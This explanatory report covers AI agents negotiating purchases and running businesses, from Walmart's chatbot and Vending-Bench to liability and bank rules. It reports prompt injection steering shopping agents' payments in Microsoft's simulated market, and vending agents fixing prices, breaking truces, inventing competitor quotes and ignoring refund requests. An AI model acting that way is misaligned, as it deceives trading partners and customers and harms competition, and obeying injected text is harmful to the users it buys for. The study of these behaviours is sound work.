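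Suppose a supplier sends Walmart one $50,000 invoice a year for shelving, and Walmart pays it after 60 days. The chatbot offers to pay after 15 days in exchange for a 1% discount. If Walmart can borrow at 6% a year, paying 45 days early costs it about $370 in interest, and the discount saves it $500. If the supplier borrows at 12%, it gives up $500 and saves about $740 in interest. Both sides gain from a deal that would be too small for a human buyer to spend time negotiating.

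Reported savings vary a good deal. Pactum claimed gains of 2.8% to 6.8% per deal in 2021. Two years later, it claimed an average saving of 3% for Walmart and said its software had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. MIT Sloan Management Review gives 7% to 10% for Walmart. The figures may cover different suppliers or use different definitions of savings. In the shelving example, Walmart could report a saving of $500 although it gained only $130.

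Suppliers seem to have liked the chatbot. About 75% preferred it to a human negotiator, and in follow-up surveys 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Most small suppliers had never been able to negotiate with Walmart at all, so any chance to do so was an improvement.

Much more money went through electronic auctions, in which people at competing suppliers enter bids and software ranks them. In 2022, Walmart used these auctions for 65% of its indirect spending, which covers things a company uses rather than resells. Up to 150 suppliers took part at once, and several rounds took about two hours. Maersk had held more than 10,000 such auctions by June 2023.

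Both companies give the contract to whichever supplier wins and don't allow further haggling. This stops a buyer from giving the business to a familiar supplier instead. But people decide who may bid and how much price, quality and service count towards the ranking, and other people decide what to bid.

By then, Walmart's international division had automated negotiations, including auctions, covering over $7 billion of spending. This was equivalent to under 2% of the well over $400 billion of goods that Walmart as a whole was buying each year.

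### Who approves the deal now

By 2025, Walmart was using AI to negotiate replenishment terms without human approval for low-margin items that it bought often, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025). This is the clearest published example of a large company giving up sign-off on negotiated terms. Walmart still sets the limits, and Revilla and Saenz don't say how much money is involved.

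Maersk, by contrast, had an employee approve the final agreement. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used what Revilla and Saenz call semi-autonomous systems to negotiate maintenance contracts. These systems can accept pre-approved clauses or adjust a price within a set range, but people make the critical decisions.

A year later, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) stated that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were running AI negotiators "at scale" and that the terms were binding. It didn't give the number of deals or their dollar value. A contract is just as binding if an employee approves it first, so the article doesn't establish that Maersk or Vodafone had stopped requiring that approval.

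Pactum now sells what it calls agents. In a press release, Pactum (2026) said that buyers could negotiate themselves or let the agents do it. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, customers set limits, which can vary by region or category, before the software contacts anyone, and their staff handle anything outside them. A company might let the software renew any packaging contract under $50,000 if the price rises by less than 2%. If a language model chose the terms within those limits, the renewal would be a delegated purchase.

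A purchase negotiated by software is not an agent-to-agent transaction if a person replies for the supplier. Electronic data interchange (EDI) connects the buyer's software to the supplier's, but leaves almost nothing for either to decide. Negotiation software has more to decide, though it usually deals with a human salesperson. Agents have bargained with each other many thousands of times in experiments, but none of the companies whose programmes are described here has reported a contract made that way.

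Some suppliers may already be automating their side. In 2023 the chief executive of Genuine Cable Group, a US company, expected his customers to use chatbots to negotiate with him, and the company was preparing its own chatbot for purchasing. A salesperson could also paste a buyer's offer into a language model and send back whatever it suggested. A person would still have approved the reply if she read it first, but if she connected the model to her inbox and let it accept offers, the deal could be an agent-to-agent transaction, and the buyer might never find out.

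### How many companies use agents to buy

In surveys from 2026, most companies were still experimenting with AI in purchasing. AlixPartners' *The Future Of Procurement* (2026) reports that about 5% had fully deployed it across their purchasing and 60% were planning or piloting it. Zycus' *Procurement AI Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 240 senior purchasing managers in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region, puts the share of purchasing teams with "autonomous AI operations" at 9%. Foundry's *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling* (2026) reports that a large majority were open to letting agents act for them, and even negotiate. AlixPartners advises companies on purchasing and Zycus sells them software for it, so both benefit if managers feel they are falling behind.

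Adoption looks higher if it includes any use of generative AI in purchasing. Among US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 25% used generative AI somewhere between choosing a product and paying for it, and another 48% were considering it, according to PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026). The 25% would include a company that uses a chatbot to summarise invoices.

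These shares describe software in use, and a company can use AI at every step while a manager still approves each order. For a rough estimate of how much is bought without approval, suppose the 9% of companies with autonomous operations let agents make every purchase from small suppliers, who receive about 20% of the budget. If these companies were of average size, agents would be making 0.09 × 0.2, or 1.8%, of all company purchases by value. The true share is probably far lower, since few of these companies are likely to let agents make all those purchases.

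Many of the new agents prepare purchases and leave the decision to someone else. In April 2026, Ramp, a company that manages business spending, launched agents that sort employees' requests, look for sellers, review contract terms and check compliance. A survey of more than 200 technology buyers by the consultancy BCG found that companies tended to see internal benefits before they got better deals with suppliers.

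### Whether rivals have to follow

In Critch's story, companies that automate their deals gain so much speed or profit that their competitors have to copy them or fail. The savings reported so far would rarely be large enough to put competitors under that much pressure.

A manufacturer with $1 billion in sales and $50 million in profit might buy $500 million of goods and services, $100 million of it from small suppliers. If a chatbot saved 3% on that $100 million, profit would rise by $3 million, or 6%, but a competitor without the software could stay in business indefinitely. If software could save 5% on all $500 million, profit would rise by half, or the company could cut its prices by 2.5% and earn as much as before. Competitors would struggle to match those prices. Whether companies need such software to compete therefore depends largely on whether it can get better terms from the main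 suppliers, with whom experienced people already negotiate hard.

The consultancies claim that leading adopters of AI in purchasing are already outperforming other companies. AlixPartners links mature use of AI in purchasing to a gain of 4.7 percentage points in EBITDA, a measure of operating profit, compared with 3.6 points for less mature companies. The 1.1-point difference would be worth $11 million a year to the manufacturer above. But the link is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be quicker to adopt AI. The less mature companies also got about three-quarters of the gain.

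Bain & Company's *The rise of autonomous, intelligent procurement* says early adopters are "compounding advantage" and cites additional savings of 3% to 7%. Its figure of $180 million from a single system is a projection. Ramp reports that its purchasing customers cut their vendor costs by an average of 16% a year, but that figure appeared in the press release that launched its new agents, so those agents can't have produced the savings.

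Gartner (2026) found less evidence that AI gives companies an advantage over their rivals. It surveyed 101 heads of purchasing in January and February 2026 and concluded that AI was making individual employees more productive but had not yet improved the results of their teams or companies.

The history of electronic auctions suggests that companies can ignore a profitable tool for a long time. Maersk's head of purchasing set yearly targets for auctions in 2009, when the shipping industry was in crisis, and every early auction saved at least 10%. Grupo Herdez, a Mexican food company, turned to automated negotiation when the pandemic threatened its survival. Both cases fit Critch's mechanism, since financial pressure made managers accept automation. Yet in 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review still described auctions as not widely adopted. Managers worried that cheap suppliers would deliver poor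 quality, and buyers feared for their jobs. Even Maersk and Walmart broadcast auctions on big screens to win over their staff.

Pressure to automate may spread more easily between buyers and suppliers than between rivals. Large customers often make EDI a condition of doing business, so a supplier has to automate to keep the account, whatever its competitors do. Negotiation software could spread the same way. When a buyer saves 3% by bargaining harder, its suppliers lose that money and have a reason to get their own software to win some of it back. Both sides could end up with automated negotiators and roughly the same profits as before. Critch's argument requires only that nobody can stop without losing out, so this would count in its favour.

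Speed matters most when an offer doesn't last. A retailer loses little by taking three weeks to agree on new shelving, but a trucking company with an empty truck this afternoon may sell the space to someone else while a buyer waits for a manager's approval. Maersk used its chatbot mainly for deals on overland transport, where waiting for approval should carry the greatest risk of losing the deal. In 2025, a person at Maersk still approved the final agreement.

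## Experiments with agents that bargain and run shops

Nearly all the evidence about agents bargaining with each other comes from experiments. The companies in Critch's story have to find trading partners, agree on terms and stay solvent. By 2026, agents could find partners and agree on terms reasonably well when little was at stake, but staying solvent was harder. Agents managed a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm that year, and neither had made a profit as of the latest reports.

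### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft, in which some AI agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. The buying agents could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version of the market had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

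A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with live music. The researchers valued a request at twice the average price of the food if it was fully met, and at zero otherwise. If flautas cost $11 on average and the agent buys them for $10 at a restaurant with live music, the customer gains $22 − $10 = $12. If the restaurant has no music, the customer loses the $10.

When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still beat a simple rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored the music, so asking the sellers questions helped.

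More choice made the agents worse at shopping. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran on a minimal reasoning setting, which may explain part of its drop.

The agents also tended to take the first offer that arrived, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market, and they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A seller facing such buyers would gain more from replying quickly than from cutting its price, so it would have a strong reason to stop having a person check each quote. This pressure resembles the one on Critch's boards, but it comes from a flaw in the buyers' models and could disappear when the models improve.

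The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which is text written to look like instructions to the model. Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of these tricks. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often sent every payment to the cheating business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tricks, but the strongest injection won the cheating restaurant an average of 1.6 out of three possible payments.

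No business in this market bought from another business, so the results have no bearing on closure. The agents also couldn't learn from earlier deals. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with the leading models of 2026, which might well compare offers more carefully.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) explains that Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and what they would pay. Each agent then had $100 to spend and posted offers in a Slack channel. In one exchange, an agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for $75. Another agent, which was looking for a bike, countered with $55, and they settled on $65.

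The employees couldn't intervene or approve anything until the market closed, when they met to swap the goods. The agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In one, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Every agent acted for a different person, so these were fully agent-to-agent transactions, but they averaged only about $22 and took place among colleagues at one company.

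Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, represented everyone in this market. Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals didn't count. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. The average price was $20.05. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

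The stronger model therefore gained partly at the weaker one's expense, and the people the weaker model represented didn't notice. Employees rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

The 12% price gap would probably be much smaller for standard goods than for a used bike, which has no going rate, because a factory can compare quotes for bearings from several suppliers. If a weaker model did make a company pay 12% more, a manufacturer that earns $50 million a year and buys $500 million of supplies would lose its whole profit. Every company would then need the best model it could get, and Critch's competitive pressure would be severe.

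### Tone, planning and the choice of model

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had language models haggle as buyer and seller over real consumer products. Anthropic considers its own results similar to the paper's findings on how a model's size relates to how well it negotiates. The instructions Anthropic's employees gave their agents made much less difference. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't sell more or pay less, and they didn't get higher prices after accounting for their higher asking prices.

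A competition led by MIT researchers found that instructions do matter. Participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents and refined them over several attempts, and *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyses about 120,000 of the resulting negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning all affected how well an agent did, as they do for people. The two findings are compatible, since contestants who tested and rewrote their instructions gave their agents far more guidance than a colleague who asks an agent once to "negotiate hard".

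*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compared nine language models with older negotiating software by putting them in a small market together. The older negotiators followed rules or used search and optimisation, and a company might reasonably prefer them because they are cheap and predictable. The language models came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families and had up to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. Each model knew its exact price limits, and the market's software enforced the rules on every offer. The strongest commercial models of 2026 weren't among the nine, so there is still little evidence on how those would bargain against one another over real goods.

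### Project Vend

An agent running a shop has to make many deals in a row, and its mistakes add up. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small vending business in Anthropic's office. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent owned the machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, which the two companies named Claudius, searched the web for suppliers, set prices and took requests over Slack, while people from Andon Labs handled the inventory.

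The first version of Claudius used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods such as Dutch specialty foods. But employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost, The Decoder reports, and at one point it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, better software for tracking customers, and more machines, including ones in New York and London. The business became profitable. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, and discounts then fell by about 80%, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend's Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI*. The same summary reports that the business had at one point reached $2,649.20 of a $15,000 quarterly target, so the profits can't have been large.

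Customers could still manipulate the agents. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded the agent running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its entire stock. Anthropic said the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and others in the industry, with total sales of a little over $14,000. Agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon's staff to place orders or restock, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The customers were unusually tolerant, and some were trying to break the agent for fun, so neither the sales nor the losses show how an agent would do on an ordinary vending route.

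### Vending-Bench and the broken price agreements

Andon Labs also tests agents on a simulated vending business. In *Vending-Bench 2*, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Each run starts with $500, and the agent's score is its average balance over five runs. According to Futurism, Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with just over $8,000. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached $11,181.87.

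Agents therefore got much better at running this business within a year. But an agent that can make 22 times its starting money in the simulation might still do badly in a real business, because the simulation left out landlords, employees and journalists.

In a version called the Arena, several agents compete at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July, they knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were. According to Reece's (2026) summary of TechCrunch's report, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle, for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

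A machine can nearly triple its profit by undercutting its rivals by one cent. Suppose 120 people a day each buy a bottle from whichever of three machines is cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 40 bottles at a profit of $0.65 per bottle and earns 40 × $0.65 = $26. If one drops its price to $2.14, it sells all 120 and earns 120 × $0.64 = $76.80, until the others lower their prices too.

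The balances below come from TechFeed and the other figures from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. (Some reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), give Opus 5's balance as $11,182, but that was its score when running alone.)

| Model | Final balance in the Arena | Truces broken, all runs | Refunds paid over six runs |
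|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $7,400 | 2 | $655 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About $7,000 | 11 | $8.54 |
| Kimi K3 | About $3,200 | 1 | Not reported |

Opus 5 also made up quotes from competitors when bargaining with suppliers. In one run it ignored customers' refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. It recognised that fixing prices could break US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors.

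Earlier models had behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The model also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This is a small version of the strategy in Critch's story, where people don't shut down the production web in large part because they depend on it.

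In at least some rounds, Andon's instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which comes close to inviting bad behaviour. An agent that believes it is in a simulation might also act differently with real customers.

It is less clear whether dishonesty increases profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 largely gave up deception but earned less than its predecessors. If companies chose models by profit alone, competition would favour the less honest ones, much as Critch's argument implies. Yet Sol beat Opus 5 while paying far more in refunds and breaking fewer agreements. These results come from a handful of runs of one simulated business, so they can't settle the question.

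### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, in April 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, by July, on Claude Fable 5.

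Luna had little trouble finding business partners. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports, citing Bloomberg, that it looked for painters on Yelp, phoned them with instructions, paid them and left a review. It interviewed about 20 job applicants and hired two. It ordered some stock from local artists, but an employee said most came from Amazon.

Luna's commercial judgement was worse. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and priced a $25 book at $48. In April it told a reporter that it could turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reports that after five months the shop had about $60,000 left and had taken in roughly $20,000, or $130 a day. Luna had estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day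 to break even.

Even $500 was probably too low. The rent is about $250 a day, and running the model cost about $20,000 over the five months, or another $130 a day. That would leave about $120 a day for the stock and two employees.

The reported loss of $40,000 is probably too low as well. If the shop spent its $20,000 of revenue and $40,000 of its budget, it spent $60,000. Rent and the model would cost $57,500 over five months, leaving $2,500 for wages, stock and painters. One full-time worker at $20 an hour would cost about $17,000 over that time, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs from outside Luna's budget.

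People also did much of the managing. An automatic monitor alerted Andon's staff when Luna broke its rules, and they could step in over Slack, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). When one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna only issued warnings and arranged training for months, because it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. After the staff told it to look for the policy and reconsider, Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed and carried out the decision, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

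One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself while an AI kept a checklist, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That may understate the role of Luna, the AI, which chose the stock, set the prices and planned the shifts.

An Andon agent named Mona manages a Stockholm café staffed by human baristas. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering, although the kitchen had no stove, and later ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases on a shelf for customers.

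A newer OpenAI model didn't fix the café's main problem. Over the summer, Mona noticed that pastries were going to waste and stopped ordering fresh food. This cut waste to almost nothing, but Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026) reports that by November the only thing to eat was a packaged chocolate ball, and customers were walking out at lunchtime. A human manager might make the same mistake for a week, but would probably notice the lost sales.

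### Ability and permission

Fortune (2026) reports that Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers". The other co-founder, Axel Backlund, said that people always supervise high-stakes decisions, according to World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the dismissal fits Backlund's better. The shop has no staff only in the sense that Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the people who work there.

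The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal traded without sign-off, and most participants said they would do it again. Yet Anthropic stated that this didn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents. A company with real money at stake has further reasons to be cautious, including its legal responsibility for whatever the agent agrees to.

In September 2026, Andon Labs offered other companies access to Pion, the platform it uses to run its autonomous businesses, as a research preview with a waiting list. The number of companies that join and the amount they let Pion spend would be better evidence of how much authority companies give agents than another record score on Vending-Bench.

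Companies don't always wait for the most capable agents before giving up control. By 2025, Walmart no longer required human approval for some negotiated terms. A year later, Luna ran on one of the most capable models available but still couldn't dismiss a worker without human review.

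## Liability, platform rules and trust as limits on unsupervised buying

US contract law doesn't require a person to approve a purchase before it becomes binding. Walmart's software could therefore commit the company to supplier terms that no employee had seen. People still stay involved in most purchases because they pay for their agents' mistakes, many shops and banks refuse to deal with agents, and most shoppers would rather check an order themselves.

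### Contracts made by software

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that almost every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for any program that acts without a person's review, including a simple script. Under Minnesota's version, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *325L.14 Automated Transactions*). A program can also form a contract with a person, as when somebody clicks "buy" on a shop's website.

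According to the drafters' comments, an automatic reorder like the pump factory's counts as the company's own act. The drafters also foresaw software that could learn and rewrite its own instructions, and they left courts free to adapt the definition to such software.

The Act protects people from some of their own mistakes. Suppose a man wants 10 lamps but types 100 on a shop's website. If the site gave him no chance to catch the error, he can cancel, as long as he tells the shop promptly, returns the lamps and hasn't benefited from them. But this rule covers only errors that a person makes when dealing with someone else's program. If his own agent orders 100 lamps by mistake, he probably has to rely on the shop's returns policy or the general law of mistake.

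Singapore's highest court applied the law of mistake to trading programs in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The program B2C2 used to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when it could find hardly any other orders. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside prices, and Quoine's software bought ether for some customers at about that price, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

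Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known. Since a program has no knowledge in the legal sense, the court looked at what its programmer knew from when he wrote it until the trade. Quoine could have escaped the contracts if the programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and had acted to exploit that, as the law firm WongPartnership explains in *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. The majority found that he hadn't. It also found that the mistake concerned how the exchange worked, not the terms of the trades, according to Asia Law Network. Quoine lost by four judges to one.

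B2C2's program was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems that can respond differently to the same input and act without human involvement. It is less clear how *Quoine* applies to them. A language-model agent may accept an offer that nobody foresaw, and its developer, the company that built the app and the user may each have written some of its instructions. It would be hard to show that any of them had the knowledge the court required, so under the *Quoine* test an agent's bad bargain could be harder to undo than a script's. Courts may well choose a different test, though.

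### What a payer has to authorize in Europe

A contract can bind a buyer even if the bank hasn't yet received permission to pay. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in a form agreed with the bank. Consent can cover a series of payments, so the directive doesn't rule out delegated purchases.

Strong customer authentication is the harder requirement. When a payer starts an electronic payment, the bank normally has to check two independent things, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the check must also apply to a specific amount and payee. This suits a shopper who approves a finished cart, but not one who is asleep when his concert tickets go on sale, because he may not know the final price or the seller when he gives the agent its instructions.

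Some payments can go through without this check. A bank may skip it for online payments of up to €30, until the payments since the last check total more than €100 or number more than five. An agent that bought €20 items could make five purchases before the customer had to step in. The seller can also collect the money itself under a permission that the customer authenticated once, as with some subscriptions. If that permission didn't state the exact amount and the charge is higher than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer has eight weeks to ask for a refund.

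Companies have more freedom than consumers. A bank can skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that the systems are secure enough, and business customers can agree to waive several of the directive's other protections. Critch's production web consists of companies, so these rules would restrain it much less than they restrain shoppers.

### Shops that refuse agents and shops that admit them

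Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, within two weeks of its launch on 8 September 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon told Muse's users that an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had accepted. It also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details (The Paypers, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*). Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

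Amazon was refusing to let another company's software come between it and its customers. It wasn't defending human sign-off, because Muse asks its users to confirm purchases. Amazon also earned over $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and an agent that goes straight to the right pushchair doesn't look at sponsored products. Amazon's own Buy for Me tool buys from other companies' websites, although it identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

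The courts have limited how Amazon can enforce such a block. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, but lost it in August. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that under anti-hacking law the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The ruling left open claims based on Amazon's conditions of use, but enforcing those conditions in court could mean suing people who were trying to buy something.

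Digiday reported that Amazon was considering a reversal around Cyber Monday. By then, its competitor Shopify had confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through Shopify's software, and Walmart, another competitor, planned to admit Muse under its own rules. The highest spending cap Walmart offers customers is $200, less than the $221 average that Forter found for agents' orders.

Before a partnership with Google's Gemini, Target shifted risk to shoppers by changing its terms so that whatever an agent buys for a shopper counts as authorized by that shopper. If the agent orders the wrong television, the customer may still be able to return it but can't easily claim that he never ordered it. US contract law would probably have led to much the same result, so the clause mainly removes doubt. It also makes it cheaper for Target to accept orders that nobody has checked. Retailers have reason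 to want this protection. Mark Bieschke of the agency RPA told Digiday that a customer may forget what he asked his agent to do and then call to complain.

United Airlines prohibits outside agents from booking flights and says automated actions could break federal aviation and transport rules. Travel makes up a large share of agents' spending through Link, so a ban by several large airlines would affect agents more than a ban by most shops.

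### Banks and borrowed passwords

In October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not give access to just any outside agent. A spokeswoman said JPMorgan doesn't permit third parties to log in with customers' credentials, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Agents can still read balances through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, but can't send money or pay bills. From 1 January 2027, JPMorgan's agreement will treat a customer who gives an agent access anyway as having authorized everything it does, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026).

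Citigroup and Charles Schwab also block such logins. Schwab said it stops 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move clients' money each week, which is very few for a firm with millions of clients. PNC goes further with an agreement, effective 19 December, that bars customers from authorizing an outside agent to start a payment or transfer without the bank's express consent, according to Webnews' *Le banche ora lanciano l'allarme per l'utilizzo dell'AI sui conti correnti*.

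Wells Fargo still allows customers to use AI tools but has changed who pays for mistakes. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), it tells customers that requests from an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The terms, which took effect on 24 November, also let the bank block a tool. According to Realtid's *Bankerna*, customers have to withdraw an agent's permission in time and keep proof that they did.

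This extends an older rule about human delegates. The bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) from May already made account owners responsible for delegates' transactions, including ones the owners "did not want or intend". But each delegate has a separate username, and Wells Fargo offers tools to limit what delegates can do, whereas it can't distinguish an agent using the customer's password from the customer.

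It is unclear how enforceable these terms are. US federal rules protect consumers from most losses on unauthorized electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Courts may have to decide whether software counts as a "person" here. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect agents' payments to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

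Banks also have money at stake. A customer with $20,000 in a checking account at 0.1% earns $20 a year. An agent could move the money to an account that pays 3.3%, where it would earn $660. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money to get a better return, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). So the bank accepts letting software move customers' money if the software is its own. The security worry is still reasonable, since a shared password gives an agent all of the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record of what the agent did.

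These bans do little to stop agents from shopping. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* notes that Muse can pay with a single-use card from Link. An agent can use such a card without logging in to a bank. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks as saying that American Express has become an authorized connection in Muse that users can limit or revoke.

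### How many people would let an agent buy unchecked

The share of consumers who said they would trust an agent with their money ranged from 9% to 31% across surveys in 2026. The wording below follows Digiday for Okta, iProUP for Visa and Zeta, and The Paypers for Riskified.

| Survey | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | How likely people would be to let an AI agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first | 31% very or rather likely; 67% unlikely, including 41% who wouldn't do it at all |
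| Visa | Whether people trust generative AI to make payments on their behalf | 23% do |
| Riskified | Whether people are comfortable with an agent spending their money autonomously, even with permission | 16% comfortable; 55% not at all |
| Zeta | Whether people would let AI buy gifts without reviewing them | 9% would |

The gap between Okta and Riskified may come largely from the answer options. Okta's two groups add up to 98%, so nearly everyone chose a side. Riskified's add up to 71%, which leaves 29% in between. If half of those had said yes when made to choose, Riskified's share would have been 30.5%, almost the same as Okta's. People can also be "rather likely" to do something without feeling comfortable about it.

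Visa's question went to US consumers and, as iProUP reports it, didn't mention review. Some people who distrust AI with a payment may be worried more about their card details than about what the agent buys. In the same survey, 61% said they would trust Visa to secure a payment made with AI, a result that helps Visa commercially. Okta and Riskified also benefit from distrust, because they sell products that could make agents' purchases safer. Zeta's figure is probably the lowest because gifts are personal.

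None of the reported questions included a price or a spending limit. Someone who would insist on checking an agent's choice of laptop might let it reorder $15 of cat food unchecked. Okta also found that 62% of early adopters would skip the review, twice the overall share. Trust may grow with use, or the most trusting people may have been the first to try agents.

### Lasting limits or frictions

The case for lasting limits is that the people who bear the losses can also prevent them. A shopper can cancel an agent's card, a shop can refuse its orders and a bank can block its logins, and courts have mostly left them free to do so. Regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, according to National Law Review. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is revising a rule on access to bank data, and the revision could settle who may act as a customer's representative and whether banks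 may charge for access. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, wants a human to authorize any money that leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

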